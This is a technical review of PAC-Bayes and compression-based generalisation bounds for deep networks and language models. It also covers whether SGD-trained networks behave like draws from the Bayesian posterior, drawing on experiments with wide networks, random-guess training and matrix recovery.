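The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for any prior distribution that an analyst fixes before seeing the training sample, so applying it does not require deciding which single distribution is the network's own prior. That is hard to decide because the architecture, the spread of the initial weights and the optimiser all affect which functions the network tends to learn.

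On this view a prior is a device for proving something, like an extra line a geometer adds to a diagram. Two analysts can choose different priors for the same trained network and derive upper limits of 16% and 60% on its error. Both can be right, because neither has claimed anything about which functions the network favours. Skalse's complaint that the guarantee is relative to a prior implicit in the machine then does not apply, because the analyst supplies the prior.

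The remaining practical problem is that a good prior puts a lot of weight near where training will end, but the analyst has to choose it without looking at the training data.

### A Gaussian around the starting point

A bound on an error rate is non-vacuous if it is below 100%, and so rules something out. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, reported what they believed were the first such bounds for trained networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9.

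1. They drew random initial weights and took as the prior P a Gaussian centred on them, with the same variance in every direction.
2. They trained the network with SGD until it fitted nearly all the images.
3. They took as Q a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and adjusted its centre and variances by gradient descent to make the bound itself as small as possible. More noise lowers KL(Q‖P) but raises the training error.

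The theorem requires a prior fixed in advance, but Dziugaite and Roy wanted to choose its variance afterwards. They therefore allowed a grid of variances and divided the failure probability δ among them. For variances near the one where the optimisation starts, this adds only about 12 nats to the KL term.

| Network | Parameters | KL, nats | Bound | Error of noisy network | Error of SGD network |
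|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Three layers of 600 | 1.19 million | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Two layers of 1,200 | 2.38 million | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| One layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% | 50.8% |

In the first row, 5,144 nats spread over 55,000 images is 0.094 nats per image. The noisy network gets 2.8% of the training images wrong, and the Langford-Seeger form combines these two numbers into an error bound of 16.1%. That is almost five times the network's test error, but the best known upper limit on the same network's VC dimension is 26 million, so a capacity bound based on it could not guarantee an error below 100%.

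For the same 471,000-parameter network, the bound depends heavily on where the analyst centres the prior. If we centre it on zero rather than on the random starting weights, and keep the variance at which the optimisation starts (about 0.0025), those weights alone add more than 100,000 nats to the KL divergence. That is about two nats per image, too many for a useful bound. A wider prior reduces this figure but adds nats for specifying each weight precisely. The prior centred on the starting weights gives a better bound, but it is hard to read as something the machine believes, because it depends on one random draw and a rerun with a new seed would need a new prior.

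The KL term can also change when both distributions over functions stay the same. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit computes f(x) = w2 · max(0, w1·x), so multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If P is a standard Gaussian over the weights, and Q has both weights centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, KL(Q‖P) is 4.6 nats. Rescaling the weights drawn from Q in this way raises it to 54.1 nats, though the distribution over functions is the same.

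Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*. They prove that the bound remains valid with the smallest KL over all such rescalings, and give an algorithm that finds this minimum for the usual zero-centred Gaussian priors. On MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, the best rescaling typically cut the KL by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. Comparing the two distributions over functions directly would be ideal, since it can never give a larger KL, but nobody can compute that KL for a real network. Yi and colleagues adjust Q instead, choosing the shape of its noise according to how sensitive the outputs are to each group of weights.

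### From a file size to a bound

A different kind of prior comes from data compression. Wenda Zhou and colleagues point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) that any compression scheme is implicitly a prior, since a good scheme gives short codes to the most likely models. We can therefore give each network a weight of 2^-l, where l is the length of its description in bits.

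Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) took this much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Their procedure, slightly simplified, goes like this.

1. Fix a decoder before seeing the data. It consists of an architecture with D parameters, a random starting point θ0 and a random matrix A with D rows and only d columns. A list w of d numbers now specifies a whole network, with parameters θ0 + A·w.
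2. Train w and leave everything else alone.
3. Round each number in w to one of L levels, and train the levels too, so that rounding does little damage.
4. Write the result to a file, with shorter codes for commoner levels. If H is the entropy of the levels in bits, this takes at most about d·H + L·(16 + log2 d) + 2 bits. With 1,000 numbers, seven levels and an entropy of 2 bits, the file has 2,184 bits.
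5. Let Q be this one network. KL(Q‖P) is then at most l·ln 2 + 2 ln l nats, where the second term pays for marking the end of the file.
6. Put the KL and the training error of the rounded network into a PAC-Bayes bound.

The file must also include anything the analyst adjusts after seeing the data. Stating d adds little to the file's length, at most log2 D bits, rounded up. A larger d lowers the training error but lengthens the file, so an intermediate d gives the best bound.

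For MNIST, the best file was 0.38 KB, or about 3,100 bits. That gives a KL of roughly 2,170 nats, or 0.036 nats for each of the 60,000 training images. If the network in the file made no training errors, the Langford-Seeger form would limit its error on new images to 3.6%. The published bound is 11.6%, which implies that the network gets about 4% of the training images wrong.

The same calculation gives weaker bounds on harder data. The CIFAR-10 file is 1.2 KB and the bound is 58.2%, so the compressed network must misclassify about a third of its own training images. The ImageNet file is 46.3 KB and the bound is about 94%. A perfect fit with a file that size would give a bound under 20%, so the compressed network must misclassify nearly three quarters of its training images. Most of the 94% therefore comes from accuracy lost in compression. The theorem covers only the compressed network,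 and does not directly bound the error of the much better one that a practitioner would use.

The bounds depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network needs a shorter description than a fully connected one when each has 500,000 parameters, and so gets a better bound. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. When the labels were shuffled, every error bound was 100%, because at most about one random labelling in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

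### Language models

Classification bounds assume that examples are independent, but the words of a text are not. One can treat whole documents as the independent examples, but language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) states that a non-vacuous bound on documents requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely impairs it.

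They bound a different quantity, the model's expected log loss when every context in the training data is kept as it is and only the next token (a word or part of a word) is redrawn from its true distribution, averaged over all positions. A model that had merely memorised which token came next would do badly on this measure, but a model could do well by learning the right odds for each training context and nothing about any other. The quantity is therefore not the loss on new text, though the two are easy to confuse.

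Let N be the number of parameters, T the number of training tokens, b the number of bits stored per parameter and V the number of possible tokens. Write C = (N/T)·b·ln 2, leaving out a negligible term. Then, with high probability:

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the value the model expects. The term √(2C) comes from mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens, which limits how large any single loss can be. Rounding loss is the rise in training loss from storing only b bits per parameter. The left-hand side refers to the model after rounding and mixing.

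A compute-optimal model has the size and amount of training data that give the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. With b = 4, C is about 0.14 for any model size. With 50,000 possible tokens, C ln V is 1.5 nats and √(2C) is 0.5. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats and training losses are around 2, so the bound is loose but far from vacuous. Training on more tokens per parameter would tighten it.

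Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They used models with 70 million parameters or more, with some interpolation for the two smallest, and dropped the largest, with 12 billion, because it no longer worked well after rounding. The bound improved steadily with size, although the two terms that make up most of the gap, C ln V and √(2C), did not shrink. The variation term did shrink, with Σ following the fit 0.27 + 8337·N^(-0.54), but this accounts for only about 0.1 nats of the improvement between 100 million and a billion parameters. The rest comes from smaller rounding losses and lower training loss.

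A second argument suggests that the gap should eventually shrink too. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each token using a code based on the current model's predictions, and then both train on that token. The message's total length is the sum of the losses during training, and the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained model. Subtracting the length of the data when coded with the final model gives an estimate of the information in the model alone, which is the area between the training curve and its final level.

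On the Pythia runs, this area grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so information per token falls as models and data grow together. At the sizes tested, however, the estimate was larger than the figure from counting four bits per parameter. The paper puts the crossover at about 20 billion parameters in one place and 30 billion in another, and both figures are extrapolations. The subtraction also gives an estimate rather than a strict bound, because a shorter description of the data could exist.

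### Priors learned from the data

If only the size of the bound mattered, there would be a much easier way to reduce it. The prior has to be independent of the examples used in the bound, but not of all data. One can therefore train a network on part of the training set, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. This is a data-dependent prior, and the effect is dramatic in the results that Lotfi and colleagues report with their own method:

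| Dataset | Prior fixed before any data | Starting from a network trained on another dataset | Prior learned from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | not tested | 40.9% |

Earlier work shows the same jump. Lotfi and colleagues report that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a CIFAR-10 bound of 16.7% with a learned prior in 2021, compared with 90% for a prior fixed in advance.

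The apparent progress in the last column comes from learning that happened in pre-training. The prior already fits the data, so the method keeps choosing files of almost no length. In the limit, Q is the pre-trained network itself, the KL term is close to zero, and the bound becomes an ordinary validation test: the network's error on examples it has not seen, plus a margin for chance. Lotfi and colleagues ran this test on the pre-trained networks alone and got bounds that matched or beat earlier ones with learned priors.

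The method in *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) has the same weakness in a more useful setting. It bounds the error of a target network exactly as trained, with no rounding or added noise. It uses a second, simpler network that already has a good bound, called a surrogate, and counts how often the two networks label fresh inputs differently. The target network's error cannot exceed the surrogate's error plus their rate of disagreement. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so the fresh inputs are easy to collect.

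| How they bound the surrogate | MNIST (measured error 0.50%) | CIFAR-10 (measured error 5.84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Gaussian prior and posterior | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Training on a small, chosen set of examples | 3.88% | 57.13% |
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.78% | 17.36% |

For comparison, a bound based on the size of the target's weights was about 300 million per cent on MNIST. The method also gave non-vacuous bounds for two small language models that classify product reviews. But for one of them, GPT-2, the measured loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, on a loss that cannot exceed 0.18.

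The best row is in effect a validation test, as Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge. The two PAC-Bayes rows above it, compression and the Gaussian, both start from networks pre-trained on 20% to 70% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 the Gaussian posterior then moves only 1.6 nats from its prior, and the compressed network improves little or not at all after pre-training. The researchers also set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to count disagreements. If they had used the labels of those images, an error of 5.84% on them would have put the limit below 7%.

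### Certificates and explanations

A certificate shows that this network will do well on new examples, while an explanation shows why training found one that does. The analyst's freedom to choose the prior does no harm to a certificate, which is valid whatever the source of the prior. But a held-out test set nearly always gives a better certificate than any of these bounds, and no one thinks that a test score explains generalisation. So the tightness of a bound cannot by itself measure how much the bound explains.

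For Lotfi and colleagues, a bound covers all of learning if its prior was fixed before any data were seen, but only the last step if the prior was learned from data. By that standard, their 11.6% error bound for MNIST, which uses a fixed prior, explains more than their 1.4% bound, which uses a learned one. Fine-tuning a network that was trained elsewhere is an intermediate case, because the bound covers the fine-tuning but not the original training.

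Even with a prior fixed in advance, the theorem establishes only that if a network fits the data and has a short description, it will probably generalise. It does not explain why training on real data produces such networks. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones, but they left open whether SGD necessarily leads to such regions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in 2025, noting that a training curve shows that the information in a model is low, but not why the curve has that shape.

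PAC-Bayes also applies to Skalse's polynomial machine, so even if every number in these tables is correct, his complaint that such theorems do not identify what is special about neural networks still stands.

### What a prior that keeps working would show

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on the compression bounds for images and the bounds for language models, thinks the bounds help explain why these models generalise. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he cites 2024 work by Goldblum and colleagues, which found that real-world data and neural networks, especially large transformers, both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. A single kind of model can therefore do well on many problems. For a general-purpose learner, he recommends combining a very flexible set of functions with a bias towards simple ones.

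This suggests a reply to the view that the prior is merely a convenience. An analyst can always find a prior that suits one network, but naming one in advance that suits many networks and tasks is much harder. If the same rule, "weight each network by 2 to the power of minus its file size", keeps giving useful bounds, then the networks and tasks must share some property that the rule captures.

There are about 2^199,000 ways to give each of the 60,000 MNIST images one of ten labels. Fewer than 2^3,114 files are as short as the one that Lotfi and colleagues found, and even if each file may get 4% of the labels wrong, together they match fewer than one labelling in 2^174,000. No choice by the analyst could have made one of these files match the real labels by luck. One does because handwritten digits have structure that this architecture can describe briefly.

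The architecture is part of the decoder, so drawing a file at random and decoding it gives a distribution over functions that is effectively an induced prior. The analyst chose the code, but the parameter-function map determined which functions got short files. When shuffling the pixels removed the structure that suits a convolutional network, that network's files became longer. In this respect, the second view of the prior is closer to the architectural view than it first appears.

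The evidence about the training method is weaker. Lotfi and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent, which has no random noise because it uses all the examples at every step. The bounds were almost the same (11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST, and 74.68% and 75.3% on CIFAR-10 with a larger network), so the noise in SGD does not seem necessary for compressible solutions.

Wilson also says that recent bounds get tighter as models grow. This would solve a problem that Lotfi and colleagues found in 2022, when their bounds favoured small networks even though large ones generalise better. But in the Pythia results the training data grow in proportion to the model, so these results do not show that a larger network gets a better bound from the same data.

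The networks in the files also differ from the networks that people normally train. Lotfi and colleagues searched for compressible solutions by training in a small random subspace and rounding as they went. They showed that such solutions exist for real data and that gradient descent can find them when confined to the subspace. Ordinary training has no such restriction, and a network that fits every CIFAR-10 image may be very different from one that fits two thirds of them and can be stored in a 1.2 KB file. The language-model bounds come closer to ordinary practice, because rounding a normally trained model to four bits raises its loss by only a fraction of a nat per token.

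## Whether trained networks behave like draws from the posterior

The marginal-likelihood bounds and Watanabe's λ/n formula describe Bayesian learners, so they apply to ordinary networks only if networks trained by SGD behave roughly like draws from the posterior.

An approximate match between SGD and the posterior can be enough to bound SGD's error. If, for every function f, the probability that SGD ends at f is at most c times the posterior probability of f, then SGD's expected generalisation error is at most c times the posterior's. For example, if posterior draws err 2% of the time and c is 10, SGD errs at most 20% of the time. If c is 50, the limit is 100%, which is no constraint. The risk is therefore that SGD strongly favours functions that are rare in the posterior.

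### Very wide networks

The distribution of trained networks and the posterior can both be calculated exactly when every hidden layer is infinitely wide and the loss is squared error. With random weights, the output of such a network is a sum of many small contributions, so the outputs at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The network's induced prior is therefore a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions with this property. Its kernel K(x, x') is the covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x', and it depends on the architecture and the spread of the initial weights.

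Let X stand for the training inputs and y for their labels, which the network must fit exactly. The posterior's average prediction at a new input x is

K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · y

Now train every layer of the same network by gradient descent with very small steps. In this limit each weight moves so little that the output changes linearly with the weights. Averaged over random starts, the final prediction is

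Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · y

The formula has the same form, with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ, in place of K. Θ measures how much a training step that raises the output at x' also raises it at x. K is computed from the network's outputs at random weights, and Θ from the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights.

For one hidden layer of ReLU units without offsets, both kernels have simple expressions. If the inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is φ, then in the usual scaling

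K = [sin φ + (π - φ) cos φ] / π

Θ = K + η · (1 - φ/π) · cos φ

The extra term comes from training the hidden weights, and η is their learning rate relative to that of the output weights, normally 1. With a single training example whose label is 1, the average predictions are:

| Angle from the training input | Posterior | Gradient descent on all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.80 |
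| 60° | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The architecture, the initial weights and the data are the same in both columns, but gradient descent generalises less far from the example. If η is 0, only the output weights train, the columns agree, and each training run gives an exact draw from the posterior. Changing one learning rate therefore changes the kernel, so the architecture and the initial weights do not fix the effective prior by themselves.

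Treating Θ as the kernel of the network's real prior gives the correct average prediction but the wrong spread. At 60°, the variance of the trained network's prediction across random starts is 0.65. The posterior variance is 0.63 with K and 0.78 with Θ (scaled to the same prior variance), so fully trained wide networks are not draws from either posterior. The difference may not show in a classifier, because only the sign of the output matters and every prediction in the table is positive.

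### Counting the functions that SGD finds

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compared the two distributions for networks of ordinary width. Skalse was a co-author, and two years later he set aside the objection that SGD is not Bayesian.

They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same label to every image in a small test set. With 100 test images and two classes, there are 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. To estimate how often SGD finds each one, they trained a network from a fresh random start until it fitted the training data, recorded its labels on the test images, and repeated this between 10,000 and a million times.

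They approximated the posterior with the Gaussian process of the infinitely wide network. With squared error, they could sample from it directly and take the sign of each output. With log loss, they needed a second approximation, expectation propagation, to estimate the posterior probability of a given labelling. The match was looser with log loss, possibly because of this second approximation.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to separate even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images. They compared a million SGD training runs with a million posterior draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases, and each function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for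 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

Accuracy alone explains some of this agreement. Only 166,751 of the 2^100 labellings contain three errors or fewer, so any two accurate learners will concentrate on a tiny part of the function space. Accuracy doesn't explain why both learners favour the same few tens of functions within it. But errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole function follows from how often each image is mislabelled. The experiment may mainly show that both learners have trouble with the same images, and other good classifiers might have trouble with them too.

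The correlation also held, less tightly in some cases, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, an LSTM on film reviews and a fully connected network on a small ionosphere dataset. It held for four other optimisers related to SGD. It became much tighter as the number of MNIST training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

Surprisingly, the NTK predicted SGD's behaviour less well than the posterior did. The functions found in ten million samples from the NTK's distribution accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, although the average error, 1.69%, was similar. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate is the cause. The wide-network formulas prove that gradient descent and the posterior can differ, but they are not a reliable guide to how the two differ in a network of practical width.

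The trained networks no longer matched the posterior draws when 20% of the training labels were random. The functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The other three quarters or so of the runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws, which is the danger described above. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the posterior.

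Mingard and colleagues explain both results with a picture of the loss landscape. A function's posterior probability depends on its parameter volume, but its probability under SGD depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes should usually have larger basins. Noisy labels make the posterior more even, so other influences on SGD become visible. The argument is heuristic, and they say they would not expect it to hold for an arbitrary learner.

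Even with clean labels, the optimiser's settings affected the error. With log loss and Adam, a common variant of SGD, the error on MNIST was 1.13% when each step used 32 examples and 2.67% when it used 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with 512 examples reduced the error to 2.14%. None of these settings appears in the posterior. Mingard and colleagues regard such differences as second-order effects, which is reasonable relative to the 50% error of guessing, but a practitioner would care a great deal if the error rate more than doubled.

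### Cold posteriors

These comparisons used an infinitely wide network to approximate the posterior. One can instead sample the posterior of a finite network by a long random walk through its parameters, but this takes a lot of computation and is hard to do accurately. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues, who used such methods in 2020, found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks.

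The dispute concerned a family of distributions with a temperature T:

weight of a setting ∝ (prior × likelihood)^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A lower, or "colder", temperature concentrates probability on parameter settings that have a high prior density and fit the data well. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) reported that averaging predictions over the ordinary posterior did worse than a single network trained by SGD, while temperatures well below 1 did much better. This cold-posterior effect suggested that the prior or the likelihood was badly wrong, or that SGD supplied something the posterior lacked.

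Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test with much longer and more careful sampling in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They found little sign of the effect and attributed most of the earlier result to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Without augmentation, the ordinary posterior predicted better than standard training, though it did surprisingly badly when the test inputs came from a different distribution from the training data.

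This largely removed the evidence that the Bayesian posterior is bad, but it did not show that SGD samples from that posterior. An average over many networks can outperform each of them, so its success is weak evidence about whether a single trained network resembles a single draw. Izmailov and colleagues also found that the predictive distributions of SGD ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, differed from that of the posterior.

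Temperature has no effect in the noise-free setting with a uniform prior, because raising a likelihood of 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged. Guess and check has no cold version, so experiments with it avoid this dispute.

### Training by random guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), tested whether a network needs gradients to generalise. They repeatedly drew every parameter at random between -1 and 1 until the network fitted the training data, then compared its test accuracy with that of networks trained with SGD. The network was a LeNet, an early convolutional design, with over 10,000 parameters. Each task used two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 2 to 32 training images.

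The training sets had to be small. If random networks labelled images like coin tosses, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses on average, and each additional image would double that. The network was so large relative to the data that Chiang and colleagues could find parameters that fitted the training images but misclassified all 10,000 test images. Random guessing seldom found parameters that bad. In their comparison, it did about as well as SGD on the test images, and its results improved as the network grew wider.

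According to the volume hypothesis, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not. If this is true, the architecture explains most of a network's success, and SGD's own bias is secondary.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks only within the same range of training loss, after rescaling the weights so that a network could not lower its loss just by making its outputs larger. They acknowledged that SGD would have done much better than guessing without this grouping, because most of the networks found by guessing had higher losses. For larger training sets, they used searches that change one parameter at a time or try random settings near the best one so far. Test accuracy was again similar, but they recognised that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since such searches do not sample settings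 in proportion to volume.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had held SGD back. Weights between -1 and 1 are large for this network. As soon as SGD fitted the images, the outputs were already large and the loss was close to zero, so the gradients almost vanished and training stopped early. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the average test accuracies were:

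| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing, weights between -1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between -1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Changing the range of the uniform initial weights reduced SGD's error from 16.4% to 3.7% but did not affect random guessing. Rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change the labels it assigns, so the range does not affect the prior over classifiers or the posterior. The posterior therefore cannot have determined which classifiers SGD found.

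Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random guessing. These networks already fitted every training image, but their loss was not zero, so SGD could still change them. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, to about the level that SGD reaches from an ordinary initialisation. At this sample size, the functions that generalise best occupy only a small share of the volume of weight space that fits the training data.

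Making the network wider improved SGD but made little difference to random guessing, and the probability that a random network fits the data stayed the same. In wider networks trained by SGD, the training images lay further from the decision boundary, a preference Peleg and Hein attribute to the optimiser. Adding layers made guessing worse, while SGD either stayed level or got worse. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, but do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

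SGD can also miss a good solution that the architecture can represent. The narrowest network generalised well after training on 400 images, so suitable weights must exist. With far fewer images, SGD found weights that fitted the training data but generalised worse. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find the better weights, and whether people need large networks partly because SGD works badly on small ones.

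### A case where gradient descent is necessary

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) replaces these experiments with proofs about a simpler problem, in which the learner has to recover a matrix (a table of numbers) from a limited set of measurements. The true matrix has low rank, which means a few patterns of rows and columns generate all its entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, much like the layers of a neural network.

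For example, suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other and the fourth entry must also be 1. In a very wide random linear network, however, the four entries are independent Gaussian numbers, so drawing networks until the first three are right gives no information about the fourth, and its posterior average is 0.

The first theorem generalises this example. As the network becomes wider, the chance that guess and check recovers the rest of the matrix approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the data. The theorem holds for linear networks and for activation functions such as tanh that are symmetric about zero. An earlier result, which Alexander and colleagues restate, shows that gradient descent does recover the matrix in a two-layer linear network if the initial weights are very small. They believe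 this is the first proof that gradient descent can generalise where guess and check fails.

The kernel formulas for wide networks cannot explain why gradient descent succeeds. In a very wide two-layer linear network with ordinary initial weights, K and Θ are both zero between different entries of the matrix, so training on three entries would leave the fourth unchanged on average. Very small initial weights must grow by a large factor to fit the data, and as they grow, the hidden layer aligns with the dominant pattern in the matrix. This is feature learning, which does not happen in the regime that the kernel formulas describe. In the 2 × 2 example, gradient descent from tiny weights produces a nearly rank-one matrix and fills in the missing entry with a number close to 1.

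Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so the prior of a deep network favours such matrices. The second theorem applies to linear networks whose weights are rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. It shows that when the true matrix has rank one, guess and check becomes as accurate as the measurements allow as layers are added. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check became worse with width and better with depth.

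These results do not carry over directly to image classifiers. The width theorem does not cover ReLU units, and it fixes in advance how closely a network must fit the data. With a stricter tolerance, guess and check might generalise at any given width. Madhow and Wang prove that random ReLU networks generalise if a much smaller network can represent the true function, although their bound also loosens as the width grows. The matrix results do show that neither the architecture nor the optimiser explains generalisation in every case.

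### Larger training sets

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images for random guessing, whereas Mingard and colleagues mostly used 10,000. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* investigates whether this difference explains their conflicting conclusions. It covers networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either -1 or 1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

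If random networks labelled images evenly at random, fitting 600 images by guessing would take around 10^600 attempts. The study instead uses the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count rare states of physical systems. The algorithm takes a random walk through the networks, flipping a few weights at a time and recording each network's training and test accuracy. It penalises combinations of accuracies that it has already visited often, until the walk spends roughly equal time on all of them. The accumulated penalties show how many weight settings produce each combination. These counts give the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image, which can be compared with the accuracy that gradient training reaches.

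Gradient training's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. The same paper describes work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who applied simulation methods from molecular dynamics to larger training sets. In many of their models, the volume of low-loss settings was greatest at test scores similar to or better than those of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough, as it does in the matrix problem.

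The parity that Chiang and colleagues reported came from a poor choice of initial weights, and the newer findings do not show parity for tiny training sets. But they suggest that Peleg and Hein's evidence for a strong bias in SGD is partly specific to small samples. Mingard and colleagues saw a closer match with more training data, which fits this account.

A shrinking gap in accuracy is weaker evidence than it may seem. If one method's error falls from 16% to 4% while the other's falls from 4% to 1%, the gap drops from 12 points to 3, but the first method still makes four times as many errors. With enough data, both methods should approach the best possible accuracy whatever their biases. The networks also had two-valued weights and were trained on at most 600 images, compared with 60,000 in the full MNIST training set.

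### Large language models

Random guessing does work for large language models when it starts from a pretrained model, one that has already gone through the long first stage of training on text. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to all the weights of such models. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size.

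A training method based on this makes several thousand random changes to a model, keeps the versions that score best on a small set of problems, and lets them vote on each answer. With 50 models voting, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same training compute, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Part of the gain came from better answer formatting, and running 50 models takes 50 times as much compute per answer.

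The method draws from a Gaussian around the pretrained weights, so in Bayesian terms its prior is one that gradient descent has already learned from an enormous amount of text. It therefore does not test whether pretraining itself samples from a posterior. Gan and Isola report that untrained models have very few useful solutions near their initial weights. Likewise, in a small network that predicts curves, they found that random changes gave useful variety after training on several kinds of curve, but not when the network was untrained.

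The direct comparisons between SGD and the posterior described above all involve small classifiers or matrix problems, and most require the network to fit every training label. Pretraining is different because the next word of a text is partly unpredictable, and a good model's predictions preserve much of that uncertainty. The closest case in those comparisons is the MNIST experiment with random labels, where SGD and the posterior agreed least. The analogy is imperfect because that network had to memorise the random labels, but the result is a reason not to assume that the close match on clean digits extends to language models.

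## Whether the bounds track the errors of real networks

If a Bayesian bound is uninformative about real networks, comparing it with their measured errors should show this. Researchers can compute the bound for many networks and datasets without first settling how closely SGD resembles the posterior. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven criteria for a theory that predicts generalisation error. Two are that it should be rigorous and quick to compute. The other five concern the errors it predicts, and they amount to three tests.

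Tightness is the distance between the bound and the measured error, and the bound should at least be non-vacuous. Ordering means that the bound is higher where the error is higher, across datasets, architectures or training methods. For example, the bound should be higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. The last test is whether the bound falls at the right rate as the training set grows. The errors of deep networks often follow a power law, n^-a for n training examples, which is a straight line of slope -a on log-log axes. The exponent a depends mainly on the dataset and is smaller for more complex data, so a good bound should have a different slope on each dataset.

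A bound can be non-vacuous without ranking tasks correctly, or the reverse. Suppose a network's errors on three tasks are 1%, 5% and 20%. A bound of 40% on all three is non-vacuous, but it doesn't show which tasks have larger errors. Bounds of 300%, 500% and 900% rank the tasks correctly but are vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

### The first large comparisons

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic generalization measures and where to find them*, tested more than 40 generalisation measures, which are numbers meant to rise and fall with the error, whether or not a theorem supports them. Most were based on the size of the weights or on flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change. They varied common training settings and scored each measure by its average performance. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that Jiang and colleagues compared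 architectures only by changing the width and depth of one design, and did not systematically vary the data.

A year later, *In search of robust measures of generalization*, by Dziugaite and colleagues, argued against scoring measures by their average performance. They found measures that gave the right answer for some changes and random seeds and failed badly for others. A measure that moves in the right direction for nine kinds of change out of ten scores 90%, but if the tenth is the learning rate, it will mislead everyone who uses it to choose a learning rate. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case, and also varied the dataset and the number of examples.

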